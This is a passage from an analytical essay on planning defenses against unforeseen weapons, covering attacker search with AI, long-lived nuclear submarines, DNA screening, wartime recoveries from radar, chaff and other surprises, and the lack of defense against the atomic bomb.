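Leaving an unknown weapon out of the calculation has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. The planner could add a line for "something unforeseen" with a probability of 1 percent, but the calculation also requires an estimate of how much each dollar of protection would reduce the loss. Nobody can make that estimate for a specific defense against an unidentified weapon, so the money for that line would have to go to general measures such as reserves and dispersal.

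Carlson and Doyle mention another common engineering strategy, accepting less than the best possible performance. In the forest, this means planting fewer trees and leaving more gaps. The designer gives up some timber every year to protect against mistakes or several sparks at once.

### Attackers who choose

A military rival looks for gaps in defenses, whereas lightning strikes a forest regardless of where the firebreaks are. The probabilities in the planner's table may therefore change once the rival has studied the defenses.

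If attacks come in the proportions that the planner expected, the average attack in the example causes a loss of about 1.2. A rival that can carry out A, B or C equally easily will choose C and cause a loss of 9. A planner who anticipated this would divide the money equally among the three, which would limit the loss to 2 whichever the rival chose. The equal division would protect less well if attacks came in the expected proportions, and it would still provide no defense against D.

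An attacker can choose to strike where a defense is weak without inventing anything. In 1940, the German army attacked through the Ardennes forest, where French planners did not expect the main offensive. Medicine may offer a similar example. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) analyzed three models of the cell division cycle and found that the fragile mechanisms were among those that drugs in clinical cancer trials target. The drug developers may not have chosen these targets because they were fragile, but a drug that attacked a robust part of the cycle would probably do less.

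AI could let an attacker examine many more possible gaps through the cheap search that Generous and colleagues describe, and the attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has a chance q of finding a way through, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose q is 1 in 10,000. A team that makes ten attempts has about a 0.1 percent chance of success. With 10,000 attempts, the chance is 63 percent, and with 50,000 it is over 99 percent. The defense is equally strong in all three cases, so we could not predict from its record of stopping the small team how it would perform against thousands of attempts.

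The calculation probably overstates the attacker's advantage, because AI agents running on the same model may keep trying similar ideas. If 10,000 agents all try the same idea, they have in effect made one attempt. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents working together could discover. They add that for decades the United States could use its own scientists' abilities to judge what its rivals might invent. That comparison becomes less reliable if a rival's AI systems explore approaches that no human team has considered.

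The defender can make searching harder by hiding how its defenses work and by making failed attempts risky. Wittmann and colleagues considered the detailed data from their follow-up study a potential hazard, so they did not publish it, and researchers have to request access through a biosecurity organization in Geneva. An outsider who tested a DNA company's screen with real orders would take a risk, since one flagged sequence can lead the company to investigate the whole order. A rival searching its own recorded data for ways to detect submarines takes no comparable risk, and the defender may never learn of the search.

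### Systems that serve for decades

A defense may cover every threat its designers could foresee and still face new ones while it is in service. For example, the US Navy is building Columbia-class submarines to replace those that now carry part of the country's nuclear deterrent. Each has a design life of 42 years, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy to receive first Columbia-class nuclear submarine in 2028*.

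The shipyard began the first boat in 2020 and should finish it before 2031, the date that Generous and colleagues give. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025) puts the first patrol in late 2030 or 2031, after delivery and substantial testing. Delivery was originally due in 2027, but 19FortyFive reports that the Navy's fiscal 2027 budget lists March 2029, partly because steam turbines and hull sections were late. More recently, Gossrow (2026) reported in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* that work rates had more than doubled. The admiral in charge of submarine programs still considers delivery in 2028 difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Delivering First Columbia-class Sub By 2028 Still Hard But More Achievable*.

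The boats' long service life matters more than a year's delay. The Navy plans to buy the last boat in fiscal 2035. If that boat takes seven or eight years to deliver, as the first is expected to, it will enter service in the early 2040s and retire in the mid-2080s. The Navy was already calling the program its top priority in 2013, before AI systems did much scientific work, so the last crews will serve in boats whose basic design is more than half a century old.

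The planners did consider that someone might learn to find the submarines. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon described submarines on patrol as "virtually undetectable" and found no credible near-term threat to them. It also promised to hedge against advances in anti-submarine warfare.

Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long service life. Suppose a rival has a 1 percent chance each year of finding a way to defeat a particular system. Over 42 years, the chance that this happens at least once is 34 percent. If faster science raised the yearly chance to 3 percent, the chance over 42 years would be 72 percent. Both yearly figures are assumptions, but they show why a change in the pace of science matters more for a submarine than for equipment that an army replaces every three years.

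Columbia-class submarines will begin with refurbished Trident missiles, which the Navy plans to replace with a new type around 2040. The hull and reactor would be much harder to change. Generous and colleagues doubt whether any credible modification would protect present systems against weaknesses that AI might uncover.

Replacing the whole fleet more often would be very expensive. In its fiscal 2025 budget, the Navy estimated that buying the 12 boats would cost $126.4 billion. In July 2026 it awarded $76.6 billion for five more of them and nine Virginia-class attack submarines (Ceder, 2026, *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*). Long service spreads such costs over several decades, but it commits the Navy to a design before anyone knows what the boats will face in the 2070s.

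### Why specific defenses still matter

Giving up specific defenses because they miss new weapons would make the old weapons useful again. If the planner in the example stopped funding defenses against threat A, a rival could use A and would have no reason to spend money inventing D.

DNA screening shows the benefit of blocking known attacks. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, screening makes it less likely that someone can obtain a known pathogen's DNA from a participating company without scrutiny. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that screening may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, although the system's developers expect advances in protein design to weaken it gradually. Many potential attackers can copy a known danger but could not design and test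 a new one, so a screen that stops only copies can still stop most of them.

Existing defenses can also provide some protection against threats that are only partly new. The Microsoft-led team responded by patching software that companies already used, and two of the patched tools then passed a harder test without further changes. A company with no screening would have had to build a system before it could install the fix.

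Inventing a new attack costs money. Suppose a known attack costs $1 million and works reliably, while a new one costs $50 million to develop and has a one in five chance of working. An attacker would spend an average of $250 million for each success with the new method, so blocking the known attack raises the cost of success from $1 million to $250 million. Some attackers will not be able to afford that, and others will need years to prepare, which gives the defender a chance to notice.

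AI-accelerated science may lower this cost, by an amount that depends on how the money is split between design and testing. If $10 million of the $50 million pays for design and $40 million for physical testing, making design free would reduce the cost of a success from $250 million to $200 million. If the attack is mostly software, with $45 million for design and $5 million for testing, the cost would fall to $25 million. Blocking known attacks therefore deters less in fields such as cyberattack, where a rival can find and test a new method on a computer.

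It also deters a rich state less than a small group. Even $200 million is a minor expense for a government that can afford nuclear submarines. The 14 in the July award cost an average of about $5.5 billion each.

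## How did defenders recover from radar, chaff and other wartime surprises?

A defender surprised by a new weapon can still recover if it works out what happened and changes its equipment or tactics in time. The air war over Europe from 1939 to 1945 provides some of the best evidence, because both sides repeatedly surprised each other and recorded their losses. Here, "defender" means whichever side was surprised, sometimes the crews of attacking bombers.

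### British radar in 1940

Radar detects aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. After detecting an incoming aircraft, defenders still have to get a fighter into position to stop it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study commissioned by the Pentagon, describes how the Royal Air Force (RAF) solved this problem before the Battle of Britain, the German air campaign of summer 1940.

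By then Britain had 30 long-range radar stations, known as Chain Home, and 31 more to detect low-flying aircraft. The stations sent their readings by landline to a filter room, where staff compared them, threw out the contradictory ones, and worked out the height, position, direction and size of each raid. Fighter Command's headquarters passed the result to regional groups and local sector stations, whose controllers guided the pilots by radio. British fighters transmitted a signal that distinguished them from enemy aircraft.

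A report of an aircraft's position could travel from a radar station through headquarters to the sectors in as little as four minutes. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers about 13 miles in that time. If the report had taken 15 minutes, the bomber would have flown 50 miles, and the fighters would have gone to the wrong place.

The RAF took longer to organize its use of radar than scientists took to get the first radar working. Scientists demonstrated the principle in February 1935. In August 1936 the RAF began experiments at Biggin Hill, a fighter station near London, to test how closely ground controllers could direct a fighter to a bomber. The experiments were planned for a few months but lasted two years, because the early procedures for sorting reports and guiding pilots did not work well enough. In 1938 the fighters practiced by discreetly intercepting Dutch and German airliners.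 During an exercise in 1939, scientists noticed that controllers often lost track of a raid as it passed from one section to another, so they recommended giving one officer the sole job of following it throughout.

### Were the German sets worse?

The National Academies attribute the British victory partly to better equipment. They say British radar had greater range and accuracy, while German systems were "limited and unreliable". The Pentagon-commissioned study, however, rates the German prototypes of 1939 above nearly all the British sets of that year, and reports that experts already considered Chain Home obsolete.

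German radar also worked in combat. On December 18, 1939, it gave warning of a British daylight raid on the port of Wilhelmshaven, and only 10 of the 24 bombers got home, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense study. RAF officer O'Dell writes in his essay *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that German sets could detect approaching bombers more than 70 miles away.

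Germany had no equivalent of the filter room. The Luftwaffe treated radar as a way to save on ground observers and attached it to the observers' telephone network, which was too slow to make good use of the information. Each air district defended its own targets. Controllers sometimes sent up fighters to investigate reports of engine noise that came from other German fighters, and in the dark the pilots fired at each other. Germany did not set up a centralized network until February 1944.

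The usual claim is more accurate for other equipment and later years. Britain led from the start in radar small enough for a fighter to carry, and in January 1939 Germany gave up research on the very short wavelengths that later gave the Allies much sharper radar. In the summer of 1940, though, Britain's advantage came from how it used the readings. An intelligence officer comparing the two countries' radar sets would have concluded that Germany was ahead. Under the four-part definition, British radar was therefore closer to a new use of known technology than to an early arrival.

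### Flying at night

The RAF responded to its losses over Germany by moving to night bombing in April 1940, four months after the Wilhelmshaven raid. It did not know that radar had contributed to those losses. A defender can sometimes reduce the harm from a weapon without identifying it, by giving up whatever has become too dangerous. But bombing at night was less accurate. O'Dell reports that in June and July 1941, fewer than 7 percent of crews came within five miles of their targets on moonless nights.

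The German air force bombed British radar stations in August 1940. The British quickly repaired them and brought in mobile replacements, and the German commander, Hermann Göring, called off the attacks. In September the Germans switched to bombing London at night, when British ground controllers could not guide a fighter close enough for the pilot to see his target.

The chemist Henry Tizard, who chaired the British committee on air defense, had predicted night bombing soon after the Biggin Hill experiments began. Work on radar for night fighters started well before the war, but the radar still wasn't ready when German bombers attacked Birmingham in November 1940. The RAF had 100 aircraft in the air, and the Germans lost only one bomber, in an accident. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 sorties for each German aircraft it shot down. New ground radars, a better airborne set and new methods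 cut this to 47 sorties. Of the 435 night raiders shot down in 1941, 357 were shot down from April onward.

Even with about four years' foresight, Britain endured about seven months of night bombing before it fielded a good defense. The Office of the Secretary of Defense study credits the new system with ending the main bombing campaign in May 1941. That is probably too much credit, since Germany was also moving bombers east to invade the Soviet Union.

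### Chaff over Hamburg

By 1943 Germany had built a strong night defense of its own. It divided the approaches to the country into boxes about 20 miles wide. In each box, one accurate radar, the Würzburg, tracked a bomber while another helped a controller guide a fighter toward it. The fighter then used its own small radar, the Lichtenstein, to close in.

A metal strip cut to half a radar's wavelength returns a strong echo, so a cloud of strips can look like a fleet of aircraft. Because the German Würzburg and Lichtenstein radars used similar wavelengths, strips of one length could confuse both.

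Both sides understood chaff long before either used it. Britain developed its version, codenamed Window, in late 1941 and planned to use it in May 1942, but held back for fear that Germany would copy the idea and blind British radar. Planning resumed in late 1942, once Britain had night-fighter and ground radars that could work despite chaff. The chiefs of staff objected again because they wanted to protect the invasion of Sicily, and Winston Churchill did not approve its use until July 15, 1943.

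Germany had run its own experiments with chaff. When Göring saw the results in 1942, he was so alarmed that he banned further work, even on countermeasures, in case the secret reached Britain.

On the night of July 24–25, 1943, 746 British bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped 92 million strips of chaff, which produced radar echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft. German searchlights swung aimlessly, and one controller told his pilots that he could not direct them because there were too many hostile aircraft. The RAF lost 1.5 percent of its bombers, compared with 7.2 percent on a raid against the same city in similar weather a year earlier. The bombers returned three times in the next ten days. The raids killed roughly 40,000 people, most of them in a firestorm on the night of July 27–28.

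British studies of the time held that a loss rate of 5 percent, sustained for three months, would make a bomber force unacceptably ineffective. The figure is easier to understand from a crew's point of view. A normal tour was 30 operations. At 1.5 percent per operation, a crew had about a 64 percent chance of finishing it:

0.985³⁰ ≈ 0.64

At 5 percent, the chance was about 21 percent. The following figures come from O'Dell.

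| Period or raid | Share of British bombers lost |
|---|---|
| Hamburg, July 1942 | 7.2% |
| Average, August–December 1942 | 4.5% |
| Hamburg, July 24–25, 1943 (first use of chaff) | 1.5% |
| Next three Hamburg raids | 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1% |
| Peenemünde, August 17–18, 1943 | 7% |
| Average over Germany, November 1943 | 4.1% |
| Average over Germany, January 1944 | 6.3% |
| Leipzig, February 19–20, 1944 | 9.5% |
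| Nuremberg, March 30–31, 1944 | 11.9% |
| Average on main night raids, August 1944–January 1945 | 1.3% |

Single raids are a rough guide because distance, cloud and moonlight affected them a great deal. Averages are more reliable, and by November 1943 the average had almost returned to its level before chaff.

### The German recovery

The Germans first responded by relying less on the jammed radars. Single-engine fighters flew directly over the burning city and looked for bombers in the light of fires and searchlights, a tactic called *Wilde Sau* (wild boar). Hajo Herrmann, a bomber pilot, had tried it over Cologne in early July, before the chaff fell. It led to heavy losses because these fighters lacked instruments for landing in bad weather.

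A second tactic, *Zahme Sau* (tame boar), sent twin-engine fighters into the stream of bombers to attack it along its whole route. Controllers stopped guiding fighters one at a time and instead broadcast a running commentary on where the stream was. The chaff helped them, because a long cloud of false echoes hid each bomber but showed where the whole force was heading. The Luftwaffe first used the tactic on a large scale over Peenemünde, 24 days after the first Hamburg raid.

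New equipment followed more slowly. By the end of 1943, Germany had fitted about 1,500 Würzburg radars with devices that helped a skilled operator tell an aircraft from foil strips, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense study. By early 1944, most night fighters carried a new radar, SN-2, which used a frequency that the strips did not affect. German fighter crews also learned to home in on the bombers' transmissions. Germany had captured an H2S set, the British navigation radar, in February 1943, and by November it was installing a receiver that could detect H2S from up to 60 miles away.

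Between November 1943 and March 1944 the RAF lost 1,047 bombers. It withdrew its Stirlings and older Halifaxes, about a third of its heavy bombers, from operations over Germany. On the night of the Nuremberg raid, the sky was clear and the bombers left visible trails. The Luftwaffe ignored a British diversion, found the main force and shot down 95 of its 795 bombers.

Britain kept up the bombing campaign partly because it could replace its losses. Bomber Command's available crews rose from 515 in January 1943 to 974 in March 1944. The Luftwaffe's night-fighter crews rose only from 309 in March 1943 to 376 a year later.

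The RAF still did not know about SN-2 when, on July 13, 1944, an inexperienced German crew landed an aircraft carrying the radar in Suffolk by mistake. British engineers found that a longer type of chaff, which the RAF had used to imitate invasion fleets on D-Day, would also jam SN-2. RAF crews were dropping it within days.

Each side was exposed for about five months, Germany because it was slow to field countermeasures and Britain because it was slow to discover the new radar. Germany had known about chaff since 1942, at least seven months before Hamburg, but took at least 12 months from first learning of it to fit its radars with countermeasures on a large scale. Britain responded to the German SN-2 radar within days of finding it, but the radar had been in wide use since about February.

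British losses then fell to their lowest sustained level. O'Dell argues that jamming was the main cause, while other historians point to Germany's loss of its radar stations in France and its shortage of fuel. His best evidence is a set of 11 trials in June 1945, when RAF aircraft flew against an intact German radar network in Denmark with its experienced operators. The operators never distinguished a decoy raid from a real one. The trials are good evidence that jamming still confused controllers, but they do not show how many bombers would have survived, because they took place in daylight without night fighters.

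### Handel's lesson

Michael Handel, who taught strategy at the US Naval War College, used the example of chaff to argue against delaying research for fear of what the enemy might learn. In a 1987 article that the National Academies quote, he called the German ban an "ostrich-like irrational policy" that made Germany lose its defensive battle at home. He reasoned that science works the same way for everyone, so both sides will usually develop any important weapon that is possible. A state should therefore assume that its enemy knows as much as it does, and stay ahead.

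Radar fits his premise well, and chaff fits it too. Researchers in Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan were all working on radar by the early 1930s, mostly in secret from one another.

Handel probably overstated the ban's effect. Germany recovered from chaff and inflicted the RAF's worst loss of the war eight months later, so the ban alone can hardly have lost the battle. But because of the ban, Germany had to spend time after Hamburg on work it could have done beforehand.

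Britain also refused to use chaff for more than a year, but it spent that time developing radars that could cope with it. Germany stopped both using chaff and researching it. A country can keep a weapon secret and still prepare for an enemy to have it, as long as it allows some people to work on defenses.

Britain expected Germany to find a way to jam Oboe, a radio system that guided bombers to their targets, so it developed versions on different wavelengths in advance. In January 1944 Germany recovered a set from a crashed aircraft and began jamming within a week, which cut the hit rate from 90 percent to less than 25 percent. The RAF immediately switched to the new versions and kept transmitting the old signal as a decoy, which fooled the Germans for more than six months.

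Handel's rule is less reliable if AI-accelerated science puts a rival several years ahead, because the defender's own laboratories are then a poor guide to what the rival has.

### Gas, the magnetic mine and the Sagger

Defenders took between a week and about six months to answer three other wartime surprises. On April 22, 1915, German troops released chlorine gas near Ypres in Belgium, the first large-scale use of a lethal gas in the First World War. The gas opened a gap several miles wide in the Allied line, but the Germans had too few reserves nearby to exploit it fully. Within days Allied soldiers were breathing through improvised wet pads. By July 6, eleven weeks after the attack, the whole British force in France had chemically treated hoods.

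Chemists recognized chlorine at once and already knew what would neutralize it. The British also had hoods that gave some protection against phosgene, a deadlier gas, when Germany used it against them in December 1915. Mustard gas, used in July 1917, was harder to defend against because it burned the skin as well as the lungs, so a mask was no longer enough.

In the fall of 1939, Germany began laying magnetic mines on the seabed off British ports. They exploded when they detected the magnetic field of a steel ship. Ordinary minesweepers cut the cables that anchored floating mines, so they could not clear these. On November 23, a naval team took apart an intact mine that an aircraft had dropped on mudflats in the Thames Estuary. Britain had laid magnetic mines in 1918, so the principle was familiar, but engineers needed to know how this one was set. They reduced ships' magnetic fields with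 electric cables and designed sweeping gear that set the mines off at a safe distance. Both measures were in wide use by the spring of 1940, four or five months after the discovery.

The fastest of these recoveries relied on tactics. On October 6, 1973, Egypt attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal. Israeli tanks counterattacked with little infantry or artillery support and met large numbers of Egyptian soldiers armed with the Sagger, a Soviet missile that its operator steered to the target by wire. After heavy losses, tank crews realized they could see the missile coming and disrupt the operator's aim. They posted lookouts, moved when someone shouted a warning, and fired at the launch position, while commanders brought up infantry and artillery to help. On October 14, Egyptian tanks advanced beyond their main defensive line and Israel defeated them. Israeli forces began crossing the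 canal the following night.

Israel already knew about the Sagger but was surprised by how Egypt used it. *Prediction and Intelligence*, the first chapter of the Israeli officer Meir Finkel's book *On Flexibility*, uses the Sagger as an example of a known weapon whose effect the victim misjudges.

Response time in these cases depended heavily on what the defender had to change.

| Surprise | Main change by the defender | Time from first use to wide use of the response |
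|---|---|---|
| Sagger missile, 1973 | Tactics | About a week |
| Chaff, 1943: first answer | Tactics | About 3 weeks |
| Chlorine gas, 1915 | Simple protective hoods | 11 weeks |
| Chaff, 1943: second answer | Modified radars | About 5 months |
| Magnetic mine, 1939 | Electric cables and new sweeping gear | About 6 months |
| Soviet T-34 tank, 1941 | New tanks | 1 to 2 years |

In the summer of 1941, German troops met the T-34, which outclassed most of their tanks. Asher (2015), reviewing Meir Finkel's *On Flexibility*, describes how Germany first fitted a better gun to an existing tank and then rushed the Tiger and Panther into service. The Tiger appeared in 1942 and the Panther in 1943. In each of the slower cases, troops fought with stopgaps for months while factories caught up.

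### France in 1940

A defender may also lose before its response can take effect. Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on May 10, 1940. It had concentrated its tanks, which were not especially heavy or numerous, in divisions with motorized infantry and air support. These divisions crossed the Meuse at Sedan on May 13 and reached the English Channel on May 20, cutting off the best French and British divisions in Belgium.

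France had seen the German army use tank divisions in Poland eight months earlier. French commanders nevertheless expected a slower battle, with days to bring up reserves and artillery. By the time an order reached the front, the Germans had often moved past the place it referred to.

The French did learn. Maxime Weygand, who took over as supreme commander on May 19, told his troops to hold villages and woods as strongpoints even if tanks drove past them. When Germany attacked again on June 5, it met much tougher resistance in several places. But the French were by then outnumbered about two to one, and most British troops had evacuated through Dunkirk. France signed an armistice on June 22.

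New French tactics therefore appeared 26 days after the first attack, almost the same interval as between the bombing of Hamburg and the German success at Peenemünde. Germany had lost a city because of chaff in the meantime, but its night fighters were largely intact. France, by the time its new tactics appeared, had lost the army that was supposed to use them.

### Finkel's theory of recovery

Finkel first published his book in Israel in 2007, according to Nofi's review, *On Flexibility*. Finkel argues that armies should spend less effort on predicting the next surprise and more on being able to recover from it.

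Finkel's first argument against prediction is that planners choose weapons to beat a particular enemy, but the enemy changes its own plans in response. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that the Americans might end a decade reacting to decisions the Soviets made at its start, while the Soviets did the same with American decisions. Weapons are also hard to judge before a full-scale battle. And concealment often works without elaborate deception. Finkel cites a study of 93 strategic attacks between 1914 and 1973, in which many attackers achieved surprise without deceiving anyone.

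In his view, an army that accepts this needs four things. The first is a flexible doctrine, meaning official ideas about how to fight that leave room for alternatives and that officers can question. Herrmann's experiments over Cologne are a good example, because they gave Germany another way to fight at night when its main one failed.

A military also needs flexibility in organization and technology, such as a mix of weapons and units that it can recombine. Israeli tank forces lacked such flexibility in 1973 but still adapted quickly, which Marcus (2014) considers notable in *On Flexibility*, a third review of the book. He attributes their quick adaptation to an informal culture in which commanders on the spot could improvise.

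That culture is part of Finkel's third element, flexibility of command and thinking. Commanders have to notice when the plan no longer fits the situation, and their superiors have to let them act on it. The fourth element is a way to learn lessons and spread them quickly. If one tank crew discovers how to dodge a missile, the other crews have to hear about it before the army can recover.

Finkel grades recoveries by result. In the best outcome, an army recovers completely and then challenges the enemy in return. The next best is to neutralize the damage, followed by only reducing it, and an army that cannot even reduce it has failed. He examines seven cases. Germany recovered from chaff and the T-34, and Israel from the Sagger and from Arab anti-aircraft missiles. He classes Britain's response to German armor and the Soviet response to guerrilla war in Afghanistan as slow recoveries, and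 France in 1940 as a failure.

The Israeli recovery from anti-aircraft missiles combined several of his elements. Asher recounts that the air force changed how it attacked the missile sites after initial losses, and that by the end of the war, which lasted less than three weeks, it had worked with industry to understand the electronic guidance of the most modern Soviet missile.

### What seven cases can prove

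The theory fits these seven cases, but they test it less well than seven unrelated cases would. All four successes belong to two armies, the German and the Israeli, while the other three cases come from three other armies. Flexibility may explain the successes, but so might anything else the German and Israeli armies had in common, such as well-trained junior officers. A stronger test would follow one army through several surprises, some handled well and some badly.

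Flexibility is also difficult to judge after the event. Germany counts as a success in the chaff case, even though its air force commander had banned research on the countermeasures. A historian who knew only about the ban might well have cited it as an example of rigidity. The judgment also depends on the date, because the German response looked complete in March 1944 but the RAF had largely undone it by September.

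Superior resources might explain some recoveries better. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) argues that surprise briefly lets a weaker attacker do things it could not do against an alert enemy. Once the surprise wears off, the fighting becomes a contest of attrition, which the stronger side can expect to win. This fits Israel in 1973 reasonably well. It does not explain why Germany recovered from the surprise of the T-34 while fighting a larger enemy, or why France collapsed before attrition could begin, even though it and its allies had forces roughly equal to Germany's.

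Asher, a retired intelligence officer, objects instead that Finkel's conclusions should not distract from learning the enemy's abilities and plans. Several of the recoveries support him. Britain needed an intact mine and a lost German aircraft before it could design a proper response, and it got both by luck. An army that could adapt quickly but had no captured weapon to study might have spent months guessing.

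For unknown weapons, the most serious limitation of Finkel's sample is that every victim could still fight after the surprise, though France could do so only briefly. A weapon that destroyed the victim's forces or government in the first few days would leave no recovery to study. We can therefore learn from the sample how armies adapt when they have time, but very little about how often they will have it.

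German engineers understood chaff before Britain dropped it, and Israeli officers already knew about guided missiles. Writing about intelligence services, Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, distinguishes "situational" surprises, which come from a known threat at an unexpected time, from "fundamental" ones, which the victim never considered possible. He classes the 1973 attack as situational. Israel had studied the Egyptian and Syrian armies for years, and once the war began it could switch on intelligence sources it had held in reserve.

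According to Bar, recovery from a fundamental surprise takes much longer, and extra money shortens it only a little. After Pearl Harbor, the United States could intercept plenty of Japanese messages but had very few people who could read them, and it could not train linguists quickly. A shortage of scientists who understood a new weapon would probably cause a similar delay. None of the five armies in Finkel's cases faced that problem with a weapon. Bar gives the atomic bomb as an example of a weapon that did come as a fundamental surprise, because Japan's leaders knew of it in principle but had thought it infeasible.

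## Why was there no defense against the atomic bomb?

In early 1940, more than five years before the United States bombed Hiroshima, two physicists in Britain concluded that nobody would be able to protect a city against an atomic bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working at the University of Birmingham, explained this in a memorandum. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), their memorandum was the first technical description of nuclear weapons and their strategic implications to reach senior officials on either side of the Atlantic. It led Britain to start a nuclear program, which later merged with the American one, the Manhattan Project.

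### A forecast made in 1940

The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* predicted that a single bomb would probably destroy the center of a big city. Frisch and Peierls thought no material or structure could resist the explosion, and they knew of no effective shelters that a government could provide on a large scale. They thought the best reply was to threaten the enemy with a similar bomb. They urged Britain to start production at once, even if it never intended to attack with the bomb, because production would take at least several months and waiting until Germany had one would be too late.

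The only protective measure they proposed was to train squads to measure the radiation after an explosion and keep people out of the contaminated area. This would save some lives but would not help the people the bomb had hit.

They could judge the weapon's effects so early because scientists had already published the relevant physics. This also made them fear that Germans might have had the same idea. They thought a production plant might be too small to attract attention, so they suggested watching for German uranium purchases and finding out what one Munich chemist was doing.

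They badly underestimated the work involved. It took years rather than months, and Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for the Manhattan Project, later said that the project covered an area half the size of Rhode Island. But their conclusion about defense did not depend on that estimate. If a bomb took years to build, a country that started late would be exposed for even longer.

### What Japan knew

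Japan also had scientists who understood nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that releases a bomb's energy. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016) describes an October 1940 report, commissioned by a Japanese general, that concluded an atomic weapon was possible. In April 1941 the army authorized the physicist Yoshio Nishina, who had studied with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, to begin research.

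A Japanese navy committee that included Nishina met several times between July 1942 and March 1943. It concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither the Americans nor the Germans could finish one during the war. It estimated that Japan would need ten years to build one, and then disbanded.

The committee had therefore identified both the weapon and the country most likely to build it. It was wrong mainly about the date, so Hiroshima was an early arrival for these experts under the four-part definition. Bar's description of the bomb as a fundamental surprise fits the military leadership better. One general asked Nishina why not use the same weight of ordinary explosive instead.

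The committee's error is understandable. Japan had very little uranium and spent only 1/400 as much on its research as the United States did, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center (2007). Judging from Japan's difficulties, anyone would have found it hard to imagine what a much richer country could do. Handel's advice to assume that the enemy knows as much as you do would not have corrected this, because the committee already assumed that about American physicists and misjudged American industry instead.

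A correct forecast would not have given Japan enough time either. Suppose that in March 1943 the committee had predicted an American bomb for August 1945. That would have been 29 months of warning. If Japan's only effective reply was a bomb of its own, and that took the estimated 120 months, the exposure would have been:

120 − 29 = 91 months

Japan would have had no reply until 1953.

### August 6 to 15, 1945

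When the United States dropped the first bomb, the Japanese government was already considering how to end the war, but not on the terms the Allies had set out in the Potsdam Declaration of July 26. It hoped the Soviet Union, which was still neutral, would help it negotiate better terms. Six men on the Supreme War Council controlled the decision, and they could adopt a policy only if all six agreed.

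| Date | Attack | Response in Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| August 6 | The United States bombs Hiroshima | The government learns the scale of the destruction the next morning |
| August 7 | None of comparable scale | The cabinet sends investigators to Hiroshima, and the foreign minister again asks Moscow for an answer |
| August 8 | None of comparable scale | Emperor Hirohito tells the foreign minister to end the war soon |
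| August 9 | The Soviet Union invades Manchuria, and the United States bombs Nagasaki | The Supreme War Council meets and splits three to three |
| August 10 | None of comparable scale | The emperor backs acceptance of the Allied terms, provided that the monarchy survives |
| August 14 | Ordinary bombing continues | The emperor intervenes again and accepts the Allied reply, which does not guarantee the monarchy |
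| August 15 | None | The emperor announces the decision by radio |

Army leaders at first refused to admit that the weapon was atomic. The navy's chief of staff, Admiral Soemu Toyoda, accepted that it might be, but argued that the Americans could have only a few. American Heritage's *What Were the Japanese Thinking?* traces this argument to Japan's own research, from which its leaders had learned how slow and expensive the bomb material was to produce. Toyoda was right about the number, as the United States had only two or three bombs available that month and expected the third to be ready by August 18.

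General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had anticipated such doubts. He thought it would take two bombs to end the war, one to prove that the weapon existed and another to suggest that the United States had many more. After Nagasaki, Japan's war minister, Korechika Anami, said that the Americans might have more than 100, but he still wanted to fight.

According to a secondhand account in *Work on the Manhattan Project, Subsequent Events, and Little Known Facts* (2009), the Japanese military responded to Hiroshima by giving its scientists three months to produce a bomb. If the story is true, the order could not have succeeded, because Allied bombing had destroyed important equipment at Nishina's institute in April and the war ended nine days after Hiroshima.

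### What preparation could have changed

Shelters could have saved many lives. Nagasaki had tunnels with room for about 30 percent of its population, but the raid signal sounded a few minutes after the explosion, and only about 400 people were inside, according to an account on ibiblio. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, an American survey published online by Atomic Archive, found that people in the tunnels had escaped injury, even close to the explosion, unless they were in an entrance shaft. It estimates that 35,000 to 40,000 people died in the city. If the tunnels had been full, and if the people in them would otherwise have died at the same rate as everyone else, the shelters would have saved roughly 10,000 to 12,000 lives.

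Frisch and Peierls were therefore too pessimistic about shelters. But people have to reach a shelter in time, and American aircraft flew over Japanese cities almost every day. At Hiroshima, the authorities had sounded the all-clear less than an hour before the bomb fell, after a single weather plane passed over. Sending everyone underground whenever one bomber appeared would have stopped a city's work, and it would not have saved the buildings.

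Japan could in principle have shot the bombers down. It was holding back thousands of aircraft to use against the expected American invasion, and some of them might have attacked lone bombers instead. The difficulty is that a defense against atomic bombs has to be nearly perfect, whereas a loss rate of 5 percent could eventually ruin a force that carried ordinary bombs. Suppose that 20 bombers each carry an atomic bomb, and that the defender has a 90 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all 20 is:

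0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

So the defender has an 88 percent chance of losing at least one city, even with an air defense much better than any that existed in 1945.

Japan had also started to protect its government. In July 1944 it approved a plan to move key offices and headquarters into tunnels at Matsushiro, about 110 miles northwest of Tokyo. HistoryNet reports that the tunnels could have survived nuclear weapons unless attacked directly. They would have been useful if the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Tokyo. The government survived both atomic bombings and could still give orders, but it could not stop another one.

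### The bomb or the Soviet invasion?

Historians disagree about how much the atomic bombs contributed to Japan's surrender. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank argue that Hiroshima had a greater effect than the Soviet attack. Hasegawa's *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (2007) argues the opposite, although he thinks neither was a knockout blow. *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* (Yoshida and von Hippel, 2016) says that many historians share his view of the Soviet role.

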